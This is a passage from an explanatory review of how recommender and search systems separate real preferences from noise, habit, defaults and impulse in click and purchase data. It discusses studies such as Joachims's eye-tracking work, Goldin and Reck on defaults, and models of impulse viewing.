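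On Amazon-book, the truncated loss raised NeuMF's recall@50 by 42%, whereas removing every badly rated purchase raised its recall@20 by only about 11%. The two measures use different list lengths, but a method that finds half of the false positives should not do so much better than removing them all. Much of the improvement probably has another cause. Dropping hard examples may stop the model from memorising individual purchases, or it may push the model towards popular books, which are also the most common in the test set. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the method can distinguish wanted purchases from unwanted ones.

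### Comparing users with themselves

One reply to the minority-taste objection is to judge each click against the same person's other clicks. In *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) added random clicks to a news dataset, 30% as many as the genuine ones. About 20% of the genuine clicks and 18% of the random ones then had losses in the range where the two groups overlapped. When they looked at each user separately, those shares fell to about 4% and 3%. Much of the overlap came from comparing different people, because one reader's normal clicks could have losses as high as another reader's random ones.

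Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fixed drop rate of 10% discards a tenth of the genuine clicks of a user who never clicks by mistake. Their method draws a few of a user's clicks at random and trains on one of them, choosing clicks with lower losses more often, so no click is permanently excluded. With matrix factorisation on the news data, this raised recall@20 from 0.0658 to 0.0769, while the truncated loss cut it to 0.0359. The comparison put the truncated loss at a disadvantage. Its inventors had tested it only with cross-entropy, but the models here were trained on a pairwise loss, which compares a clicked item with an unclicked one. When Zhang and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, the truncated loss helped slightly.

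This protects readers whose tastes are consistently unusual. It does less for someone who mostly buys crime novels but once bought a guide to lichens, because the guide stands out among that person's own purchases too. Random clicks are also easier to detect than real mistakes, which tend to cluster on particular items and layouts.

### Weaker denoising for rare items

Zeng and colleagues instead reduce the amount of denoising for unpopular items. If $w$ is the weight that a method like the reweighted loss would give a purchase, their popularity-aware denoising (PAD) uses

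$$w_{\text{PAD}} = (1 - s) + s\,w$$

where $s$ is the item's popularity relative to the most popular item, usually raised to the power 0.5. If the lichen guide sells 1% as many copies as the top seller, $s$ is 0.1, and its weight in the example rises from 0.63 to 0.96. The cost is that a mistaken purchase of a rare item also keeps nearly its full weight.

Zeng and colleagues compared the methods on several models, including LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items. The figures are recall@50.

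| Training method | GMF, Amazon-book | GMF, Yelp | LightGCN, Amazon-book | LightGCN, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1222 | 0.0857 | 0.1766 | 0.1215 |
| Truncated loss | 0.1294 | 0.0885 | 0.1351 | 0.0989 |
| Reweighted loss | 0.1231 | 0.0868 | 0.1394 | 0.0932 |
| Each user's own losses | 0.1222 | 0.0857 | 0.1731 | 0.1059 |
| PAD | 0.1369 | 0.0971 | 0.1749 | 0.1140 |

PAD did best with GMF, but with LightGCN, ordinary training beat every denoising method. On Amazon-book, replacing GMF with LightGCN raised recall by 45%, while adding PAD to GMF raised it by 12%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths out some noise by drawing on neighbouring users and items. They did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation, so the smaller differences may not mean much. However, the truncated loss cut LightGCN's recall on Amazon-book by nearly a quarter.

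### Asking a language model

Other researchers have concluded that the purchase record alone cannot separate unusual choices from mistakes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn of "over-denoising", especially for items with little history, and add information from a language model (*Empowering Denoising Sequential Recommendation with Large Language Model Embeddings*). *Large Language Model Enhanced Hard Sample Identification for Denoising Recommendation* (2024) describes an earlier method that uses a language model to decide which hard examples to keep.

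*Hard vs. Noise* (Song, Chao and Liu, 2025) describes a way to separate genuine purchases from noise. A trained recommender first flags purchases that it scores as unlikely. A language model then rates how well each flagged item fits the user as high, medium or low, once from a written profile of the user and once from other items the user chose. The method counts a flagged purchase as genuine only if both ratings are high, and treats the other flagged purchases as noise. Because the language model sometimes invents connections, the method also includes a further training step. Song and colleagues report better recommendations.

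The language model can recognise that someone who buys headphones might want a guitar, even if few customers have bought both. But it judges whether a purchase makes sense, and people buy things that don't fit their profile. It could easily rate the lichen guide as a poor fit for a crime reader and a disappointing crime novel as a good fit.

*Post-Training Denoising of User Profiles with LLMs in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2026) uses a language model to edit the list of past items that a trained recommender receives about a user, and leaves the recommender itself unchanged. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses language-model agents to simulate users and produce mistaken actions with known labels, which can be used to train a detector. How well the detector works on real logs depends on whether the simulated mistakes resemble real ones.

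### Long views of unwanted videos

How much of a video people watch after clicking can be a poor guide to whether they wanted it, even though they can stop watching a video they dislike. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) tested this on KuaiRand, a month of records from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, where users can press "Do not recommend" or "Report" on a video. Among 7,601 users who did so at least once, the share of a video watched had the same distribution for flagged and unflagged videos, with one peak near zero and another near the full length.

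People sometimes watched a video for longer when they were about to flag it. When users flagged a video only on the second viewing, they had watched it for an average of 0.5 seconds the first time and 10.7 seconds the second. De Toni and colleagues suggest that users may examine unwanted content more closely before they flag it. Users may also spend some of the extra time finding the flag button, which takes several taps. A system that learns from watch time would treat the second viewing as much stronger approval.

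De Toni and colleagues propose very short views as an early sign of unwanted content. Their comparison gives little support for this, because short views were about as common among videos that nobody flagged as among flagged ones. They also caution that a rating below 3 does not prove an item was unwanted or harmful, since the item may only have fallen short of expectations.

The flags are clearer but scarce, a problem chatbot developers also have with ratings of answers. About 60% of these users flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and 96% flagged fewer than one in 100. Many people probably skip what they dislike, so an unflagged video may still be unwelcome.

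### Requiring repeated evidence

Another approach is to infer nothing from a single act. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took this approach to build a test of how well AI assistants understand their users. They started with more than a million social-media events, only about 5% of them explicit feedback. For each event other than a skip, a language model proposed up to three preferences that might explain it and gave each a confidence score. A proposed liking needed a score of at least 0.75, and a proposed dislike at least 0.55.

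The researchers then looked for support elsewhere in the user's history. Each explicit event that agreed with the preference added 1 point and each implicit one added 0.5, while contradictory events weakened the claim. A long-term preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence (20 likes or saves) or 50 from implicit evidence (100 long views). A short-term interest needed only 3 points. A single skip did not count, since the person might have been busy or distracted, but many similar skips within a short time could count as a dislike.

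Jiang and colleagues chose these thresholds by trial on their own data. Nobody can ask the users whether the resulting preferences are right, because each user is a composite drawn from the pooled records of about ten real people. The high thresholds should filter out most isolated slips and passing moods, but not repeated errors caused by the layout. They also make minor interests harder to detect. Someone who lingered on 60 posts about lichens during the 30 days of records would earn 30 points, enough for a short-term interest but not a lasting one.

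## Habit: the top search result, the usual brand and the default option

Requiring repeated evidence before inferring a preference helps filter out one-off mistakes but not habits, because habits are also repeated. A log showing that someone bought the same margarine every week for a year could come from a shopper who compared brands each time, or from one who compared them once and then kept buying the same one out of habit.

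To test whether people choose an option because they like it best, researchers change something that should not affect their preferences, such as the order of a list, last week's prices or the default option. If choices change too, at least some people were not choosing on the merits of the options.

### Clicking the top search result

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's own ranking. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. This could be because Google had put the better result first.

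The researchers therefore ran a second phase with 22 more students, 16 of whom gave usable eye-tracking data. Software sitting between the browser and Google altered the results before they reached the screen. Six of the 16 students saw the normal ranking, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected anything. The counts that Joachims and colleagues give for the normal and swapped pages work out as follows:

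| | Clicked when shown first | Clicked when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first choice | 42% of pages | 12% of pages |
| Google's second choice | 34% of pages | 8% of pages |

Moving a result from second place to first multiplied its clicks by roughly three and a half to four. Position affected clicks much more than which of the two results was shown there.

Judges also ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked. On pages where the student clicked exactly one of the top two results, the upper one got 34 of 36 clicks when the judges preferred it, 20 of 24 when they rated the two equally, and 15 of 24 when they preferred the lower one. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, since the students seem to have relied on Google to put the best result first. They treated each page as independent in their significance test, but only 11 students produced these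 clicks, so one or two people with a strong habit could account for much of the effect.

The students still judged the results to some extent, however. On reversed pages they looked at more results, and the average position of a click moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also settled for worse results when the page had nothing better. A click therefore suggests that the student probably preferred that result to the others they looked at, which is weaker evidence than a sign that it was what they wanted.

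Clicking the top result without comparing is also a reasonable policy. On normal pages where the judges preferred one of the top two results, they preferred the upper one 36 times out of 56, so a searcher who always clicks the top one gets the better result nearly two thirds of the time with no effort. But if Google then trains on that click, it is mostly learning from its own ranking.

One remedy is to use only clicks that skip a higher-ranked result. If a searcher skips the second result and clicks the third, the system infers that they preferred the third to the second. In the first phase, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between judges. Joachims (2007) found that such comparisons are also reasonably accurate across a series of reworded searches. But this method can't infer a preference from a click on the top result, because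 there is no higher result to skip.

### Weighting clicks by position

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, also point out that that remedy can only produce preferences that contradict the current ranking, so a system trained on them tends to reverse the ranking. They instead keep every click and give more weight to clicks in positions that people rarely look at.

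The method depends on propensity, the probability that a person acts, or has the chance to act, whatever they think of the item. For a chatbot, that might be how readily someone copies answers of any quality. For a search page, it is the probability $p_k$ that a searcher looks at position $k$. In the simplest version, people click a result if they look at it and it is relevant to them, and not otherwise. Let $r$ be 1 if the result is relevant and 0 if it is not, and let $c$ be 1 if the searcher clicks. The average value of $c$ is then $p_k r$, so

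$$E\!\left[\frac{c}{p_k}\right] = \frac{p_k\, r}{p_k} = r$$

Dividing each click by its propensity cancels the effect of position on average, and this is called inverse-propensity weighting.

Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. Result A is always first and result B second. Of these people, 90% look at the first position and 45% at the second, and whether they look doesn't depend on what they want.

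| | A, shown first | B, shown second |
|---|---|---|
| People who want it | 300 | 400 |
| Clicks | 270 | 180 |
| Clicks divided by propensity | 300 | 400 |

Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. With raw clicks, keeping A first scores 270 × 1 + 180 × 2 = 630 and putting B first scores 720, so A stays on top. With weighted clicks, keeping A first scores 1,100 and putting B first scores 1,000, so B correctly moves up.

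The system has to know the propensities, which are the chances that a searcher looks at each position. Joachims and colleagues estimate them in a small pilot that randomly moves lower results to the top. Moving a result does not change how relevant it is, so any change in its clicks must come from the position. They report that the weighted method substantially improved a working search engine. However, the weights also magnify mistakes. If only one searcher in 50 looks at a position, an accidental click there counts as 50 clicks.

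Weighting clicks by how often people look at each position does not correct for their trust in the search engine. The students in the eye-tracking study looked at the top two results about equally, so the two positions would get nearly equal weights, and the top result would keep almost all of its advantage. In the example, suppose 20% of the people who look at the top result without wanting it click it anyway, because they assume the search engine knows best. Of the 900 people who look at A, 630 do not want it, and 126 of those click. Added to the 270 clicks from people who do want it, that gives A 396 clicks. Dividing by 0.9 gives 440, which puts A ahead of B again.

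These extra clicks come from people who do not want the result, so the system has to subtract them. If $t_k$ is the probability that someone who looks at position $k$ clicks without wanting the result, and $C$ is the click rate, then the share of people who want it is

$$R = \frac{C/p_k - t_k}{1 - t_k}$$

For A, that is (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 30%, which is correct. A better weight, chosen by moving results around and comparing their clicks, cannot replace this step. With the same numbers, a result that everyone wants would get 900 clicks in first place and 450 in second, a ratio of two to one. A result that nobody wants would get 180 clicks in first place and none in second, so no single ratio fits both. The worst results gain the most from trust. One way to measure $t_k$ would be to put results that judges consider irrelevant at the top for a few searches and count the clicks.

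### Buying the same brand again

With groceries, there is often no list to reorder, and shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. This is partly because their tastes are stable. But the last purchase may itself make the next one more likely, an effect economists call state dependence.

The two are hard to tell apart in a purchase log. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, show this with simulated shoppers who choose among three brands. The value of a brand to a shopper on a given trip is

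$$u = \delta + \gamma L + \varepsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the shopper's stable taste for the brand, $L$ is 1 if they bought it last time and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 1. In one simulation, each shopper's favourite had a lead of 1.67 in $\delta$, and past purchases had no effect. In another, the lead was only 1, but having bought a brand last time added 0.67. Shoppers repeated their previous choice about 65% of the time in both. A recommender that assumed no habit would overestimate the second group's liking for their favourite by two thirds.

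Price changes offer a way to separate habit from taste. Suppose two shops with similar customers each have 1,000 customers, 200 of whom buy brand B in a normal week. One shop discounts B for a week, and 500 people buy it. The next week, the price returns to normal. If only taste matters, both shops should sell 200 again. If the shop that ran the discount sells 230, then about one in ten of the 300 people who switched has stuck with B. The comparison should include all the customers at both shops, because the people who switched probably liked B more than those who did not, and comparing only those two groups would confuse taste with habit.

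Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that past purchases still affected brand choice after they allowed for wide differences in taste. Temporary likings that last for several shopping trips didn't explain the pattern either. They considered three causes: loyalty, where buying or using a brand makes the person like it more; the effort of searching for alternatives; and learning about a brand by trying it. They concluded that their data fitted loyalty. If so, many of these habits had become preferences, although a shopper could have come to prefer a brand because they once bought it at a discount.

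Later work gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect. A purchase log starts partway through a shopper's buying history, so the first recorded purchase already reflects both taste and earlier habit. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) found that common shortcuts for handling that first purchase could distort the estimate of state dependence by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5. Levine and Seiler add that a discount may come with advertising or a better place on the shelf. If the display stays up after the price returns to normal, it could explain the extra 30 sales in the example without any habit.

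### When the usual brand runs out

Levine and Seiler used hurricanes as a cleaner reason for people to switch brands. Before a storm, people buy large amounts of bottled water, so their usual brand is more likely to run out. Using household purchase records around 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017, they mainly compared 2,201 affected households that bought water regularly with 3,866 unaffected ones. They could not see empty shelves directly, but in the two weeks around a storm, the share of brands that were new to the household rose from about 20% to 30%. This increase came a week after the rush to buy began, when stocks would have been low.

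Households went straight back to their earlier pattern. If the last purchase affected the next one, some should have stayed with the new brand for a while. When Levine and Seiler applied the usual price-based method to bottled water, they did find state dependence, about as large as others had found for margarine. That method implied a stock-out effect far outside the range consistent with the hurricane data.

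This is strong evidence that one forced purchase of bottled water does not create a habit, but weaker evidence that habit plays no part in buying water. The test measures the effect of the most recent purchase, and a household that has bought the same water for ten years may return to it out of a habit that one storm cannot break. A longer interruption might break it. Levine and Seiler mention a study of an earthquake in Chile that damaged the factories of two leading beer brands and kept their beer off the shelves for several weeks. Afterwards, those two brands had lower market shares and smaller brands had higher ones. Drinkers may have lost a habit or discovered a beer they liked better.

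### Staying with the default

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out to refuse. Each customer sees only one version, so nobody can observe who would have chosen differently under the other.

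The two percentages still reveal a good deal. The 40% who opt in have gone against the default, so they would presumably also share their data if sharing were the default. By the same reasoning, the 35% who opt out would not have opted in. That leaves 25% who go along with whichever default they get. Among the 75% who choose the same way under both, the share who want to allow the use of their data is 40/75, or 53%. In general, if $Y_0$ is the share choosing an option when it is not the default and $Y_1$ the share when it is, then the share of these consistent choosers who prefer it is

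$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0 + (1 - Y_1)}$$

Goldin and Reck set out four assumptions behind this formula:

- The default does not change what people want. It could do so if they took it as advice.
- The people who see each version are alike, as they would be if the company assigned them at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults really does prefer it.
- Nobody is contrary, choosing an option only when it is not the default.

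The assumption about consistent choosers is the most doubtful when the aim is to separate preferences from mistakes. An employee who always gives in to the wish for money now might stay out of a pension plan under either default, and the formula would count that as a preference for not saving.

Goldin and Reck apply the formula to a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up to take part, and 49.1% did. Afterwards the firm enrolled them automatically unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part.

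| Employees who would | Share |
|---|---|
| Enrol under either default | 49.1% |
| Stay out under either default | 14.1% |
| Follow the default | 36.8% |

Of the 63.2% of employees whose choice did not depend on the default, 77.7% preferred to enrol. A system that treated enrolment as a preference would have estimated that 49% of employees wanted the pension if it was trained on the earlier records, and 86% if it was trained on the later ones.

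### What the others want

The preferences of the 36.8% who followed the default are harder to infer. Their choices alone are consistent with all or none of them wanting the pension, so any estimate for the whole workforce needs a further assumption about them. Goldin and Reck compare several such assumptions.

| Assumption about those who follow the default | Share of them who want to enrol | Share of all employees who do |
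|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as the consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they are the people for whom the choice matters least | 56% | 69% |

In groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of the consistent choosers wanted to enrol. People who follow defaults therefore probably want the pension somewhat less than the rest, contrary to the assumption that everyone wants the same. The two more careful estimates for the whole workforce, 75% and 69%, are fairly close, but they differ much more for the people who followed the default, the group a designer would be choosing for.

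Goldin and Reck suggest an experiment that could narrow this down by changing something that affects how easily people choose for themselves but not what they want, such as the number of forms. In their invented continuation of the privacy example, the change raises the proportion of customers who share their data from 40% to 45% under opt-in and lowers it from 65% to 50% under opt-out. The group that follows the default therefore shrinks from 25% of customers to 5%. Of the 20% who now choose for themselves, 5 percentage points want to share their data and 15 do not. Only a quarter of this group wants to share, compared with 53% of the customers who had chosen consistently all along, so treating the two groups as alike would have been a serious mistake.

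### When a habit is a preference

People have good reasons not to compare options every time. In one of Goldin and Reck's models, a person thinks about a choice only if the difference between the options is worth more than the effort of thinking. Someone who then follows the default reveals that little is at stake for them, but not which option they like better. They may well prefer not to have to choose, in which case a recommender that keeps offering their usual news site is serving that preference.

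Other people keep what they have because they never get round to changing it. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tried to measure how much each reason contributes to people's use of search engines. They recruited 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers, 96% of whom mostly used Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

One group had to choose a default search engine and then got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users picked Microsoft's Bing. On this evidence, using Google is a settled choice, since people confirm it when made to think about it.

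Another group was offered payment, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then chose freely. Of the Google users who switched for $10, 33% kept Bing. Two thirds of the participants who actively chose to stay with it said it was better than they had expected. They had chosen Google sincerely, but because of a low opinion of a search engine they had hardly used. Asking people to confirm a habit is a poor test of it if the habit has kept them from trying anything else. However, more than half of those who kept Bing also said they had got used to it, so some may have swapped one habit for another.

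The clearest evidence of inertia came from people who accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change back, and 60% were still using Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months. Allcott and colleagues asked those who had kept Bing for their reasons. 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. A system that treated two months of daily searches as a preference for Bing would have been wrong about at least two in five of these users.

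The researchers also reversed the order of Bing's ordinary search results for some of the people they had paid to try it, much as Joachims and colleagues had done with Google two decades earlier. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The experiment could have missed a drop of up to nine points. Even so, the effect of the worse results was clearer in people's ratings than in their choice of search engine.

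Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and estimated that the effort of switching was negligible, while 34% of users were persistently inattentive. This suggests that people who stayed with an unwanted default were mostly not weighing the effort against the benefit. But many also had little at stake. The typical Chrome user in the model would accept $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and a $1 payment was enough to raise Bing's share among Google users to 31%.

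These tests suggest that a habit is better evidence of preference when the person has tried the alternatives and returns to the usual option after an interruption. Running such tests can leave people worse off. In the researchers' simulations, making Bing the default on every browser would cost the average user $73 a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose after a while would leave users about as well off as they are now, and Google's market share would fall by 15 percentage points. A recommender could likewise let people try something outside their routine before asking them what they want.

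## Impulse viewing and the user who wishes they had stopped

Someone who opens a video app planning to watch for five minutes and closes it an hour later may have meant to watch each video and still wish afterwards they had stopped sooner. They may set a time limit for the next day.

### A fast system and a slow system

Kleinberg and colleagues, who described the party guest and the bowl of chips, also built a mathematical model of such sessions. In the model, a fast system and a slow system share control of the user. The fast one reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the slow one looks ahead and compares the session with other ways of spending the time. The user watches one item after another, and after each item one of two things happens:

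- With probability $p$, the item appealed to the fast system, and the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- Otherwise the slow system decides. The user continues if they are still getting something out of the session, and leaves if they have had enough.

Each item is worth $v$ on average to the slow system while its interest lasts. After each item, its interest continues with probability $q$ and otherwise ends. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing to the slow system. For each item watched, the user gives up $W$, the value of whatever they would be doing instead.

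A session therefore has two phases. The slow system's interest lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, with a net gain of $v - W$ on each. The user then keeps watching until an item fails to appeal to the fast system, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average and loses $W$ on each. Adding the phases gives

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

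The slow system also decides whether to open the app. It does so only if the net value is positive, given that the fast system may take over. If it is, continuing is also worthwhile while the interest lasts, because the items already watched do not change the odds.

Suppose that $W = 1$, $v = 2$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$. The user wants five items on average and watches one more on impulse, for a net value of 4. The platform then tries four changes to the feed:

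| Feed | Value per item | Items wanted | Extra items on impulse | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to stop watching ($p = 0.8$) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer ($q = 0.875$) | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Padded out ($q = 0.875$) | 1.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Harder to stop, but better ($p = 0.8$) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

Every change raises viewing from six items to nine, but two make the user worse off and two make the user better off. A platform that records only session length can't tell the harmful changes from the helpful ones. The padded feed shows that impulse is not the only problem. It is like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

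Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising viewing fails to maximise value only if the most-watched content appeals more to the fast system, or holds the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item. If little of the content is hard to stop watching and all of it is worth about the same, a platform that maximises viewing does nearly as well for its users as one that could measure value directly.

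If the platform can only make the original feed harder to stop watching, viewing peaks at ten items, when $p$ reaches 5/6 and the net value is zero. If $p$ rises any further, the user stops opening the app, so sessions would be longest just before the user left. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

### Telling the feeds apart

The simplest test Kleinberg and colleagues propose is to survey users about their satisfaction. Survey answers are scarce, but the platform does not have to train on them. It can use them to check whether changes that lengthened sessions also raised satisfaction, and rely less on session length if they did not.

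It can also compare long sessions with short ones. In the feed that stays interesting for longer, the formulas imply an average net value of 7.4 for a 10-item session and 17.3 for a 20-item session. In the feed that is only harder to stop watching, both average 1. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also hard to stop watching.

Real sessions may not show such a clear pattern. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes an earlier study of 86,402 sessions of app use, in which length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. It mattered more whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit. In the model, a flat relationship can mean that the feed is hard to stop watching, but in real data it could also arise because longer sessions are better for some people and worse for others.

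Another option is to ask people how long they want to spend on the platform and compare that with how long they do spend. The difference measures impulse viewing, but minimising it would be a poor goal. Users who stay away altogether have no unwanted viewing, and the last feed in the table leaves the user better off than the original feed despite having four unwanted items per session.

Designers can get evidence of impulse viewing without a survey by changing the interface. A suggested break gives the slow system a chance to take over, so it should have little effect on someone who is still interested and a large effect on someone watching only on impulse. In the feed that is harder to stop watching, four of the nine items are unwanted, compared with one of nine in the feed that stays interesting. Breaks at random points should therefore end sessions about four times as often in the first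 feed. Similarly, if autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, gossip viewing probably depends more on impulse. Both tests assume that the designer is right about how a break or autoplay affects the user.

Finally, the platform can count how many people open the app each day. If that number falls while sessions get longer, people who have better things to do may be staying away.

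### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, developed this last idea into a method for learning each user's preferences. Their premise is that worthwhile sessions keep bringing people back, whereas the pull of an impulsive session soon fades. They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of visits at time $t$ is

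$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{s<t}\left[a_s r_1 e^{-r_1(t-s)} + b_s r_2 e^{-r_2(t-s)}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and the sum runs over all past visits $s$. Each past visit triggers on average $a_s$ further visits through impulse and $b_s$ through lasting value. The rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ set how fast the two effects fade, and the method assumes that impulse fades faster. Both $a_s$ and $b_s$ depend on what the user saw during the visit, so the system can learn which features of the content bring the user back quickly and which bring them back later.

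Suppose that impulse fades at a rate of 4 a day and value at a rate of 1 a day, which gives half-lives of about four hours and 17 hours. A thousand gossip sessions trigger 400 return visits through impulse and 100 through value, while a thousand science sessions trigger 100 through impulse and 400 through value. Both kinds of session lead to 500 returns, so a platform that only counted returns would see no difference. But about 275 of the returns after gossip come within six hours, compared with about 150 after science.

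Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data the method can separate the two effects if several conditions hold. The fading rates must differ, the sessions must cover enough kinds of content, and there must be some interval in which the feed stays the same whenever the user arrives. A session's content must also not depend on when the user visited before. Most feeds would break the last condition, because they choose what to show based on the user's past behaviour.

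Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data that followed the model's rules. With fading rates of 4 and 1, it recovered the simulated user's preferences and found the most valuable items. When impulse and value conflicted even slightly, a recommender that maximised both together got only about half as much value. When impulse and value faded at the same rate, the method could not separate them. That test also used about a million sessions from one simulated user, which would take someone who opens an app 20 times a day about 140 years. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling users who behave alike, which would help if those users also want the same things.

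Habit is a more serious problem, because it can bring people back for a long time even when the visits are worth little to them. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. If some kinds of content are more habit-forming than others, the method would count the slow-fading effect of that content as value. In the Bing experiment, people who had forgotten to change their search engine back kept returning to it for two months.

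Notifications could also mislead the method. A message that brings a user back ten minutes after a session would make the session look impulsive, and one that brings them back the next day would make it look valuable. If the platform sends more next-day messages about some kinds of post than others, the method would overestimate how much users value those posts. The platform could include its messages in the model, since it knows when it sent them, but it has no such record of when users return out of habit.

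### How much use people would cut

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) measured habit and impulse in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Randomly chosen participants could set daily time limits for their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that restricted their use. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The effect shrank only slightly over that time, so novelty probably does not explain it.

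The researchers also offered randomly chosen people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the bonus lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Use in one month evidently affects use in the next, even when the apps are just as worthwhile as before. The return-visit method would treat an effect that lasts for weeks as a sign of value.

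Allcott and colleagues then estimated that without self-control problems, people would use these apps for 48 fewer minutes a day (31% less). This is more than twice the 22-minute reduction they observed, because in their model using the apps less today also weakens the habit that drives later use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. Participants had also volunteered, during the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. The observed 16% reduction needs fewer assumptions, though it too might have been smaller without that guidance.

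Neither figure shows which minutes people would give up. If people would cut every kind of content by the same proportion, a recommender trained on viewing time would still rank the content correctly. *Before You Scroll Again* reviews evidence that the cuts would be uneven, since people rarely regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling through feeds and following recommendations. If so, viewing time would overstate the value of the items the recommender chose.

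### Fast choices and biased feeds

Impulse can also affect whose posts people respond to. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly attached names to the recommendations to signal the strangers' race and gender. Half-conscious favouritism should affect quick choices more, so they gave some participants five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, and others 15 minutes and a clock that showed only minutes.

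Unhurried participants chose recommendations from people in their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than recommendations from people outside it, and rushed participants 3.1 points more often. A recommender trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment with 753 white men supports the explanation less well. Their favouritism was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 when they were not, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The recommender trained on rushed choices still showed more bias, at 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unrushed choices. Agan and colleagues point out that ranking by predicted clicks can turn a slight difference in click rates into a gap of several places. That explains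 how a recommender can show more bias than the people it learned from, but not why rushing would have increased the bias here, since the rushed participants showed no more favouritism than the others.

They also audited two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed learns from quick reactions to posts, while People You May Know, which suggests new friends, learns from choices that users say they make with more thought. In the United States, 662 users went through the first 60 posts in their feed and rated how much they wanted to see each one posted by a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no difference in the friend suggestions of 436 users. In India, they compared Hindus and Muslims and found a gap of 1.11 places in the News Feed, but again detected none in the friend suggestions.

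In a subset of 104 American users, own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The feed was less biased than the users' behaviour but more biased than their stated wishes, as one would expect if it learns partly from quick reactions.

However, the two algorithms differ in many other ways. For instance, friend suggestions may depend heavily on mutual friends. The researchers also asked users how familiar each suggested person was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend, so the two audits did not control for the same thing. Together with the film experiments, the audits make the explanation plausible but do not isolate speed as the cause.

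Agan and colleagues propose two corrections. A platform could survey a small sample of users, learn which kinds of content people click on more than they say they want, and adjust the ranking for everyone. Or it could compare a quick action, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as writing a comment, and treat the difference as a sign of impulse. The second is cheaper, but a comment can take thought and still be angry. Surveys of users of the social network X have examined this problem.

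### Recommending what people would ideally read

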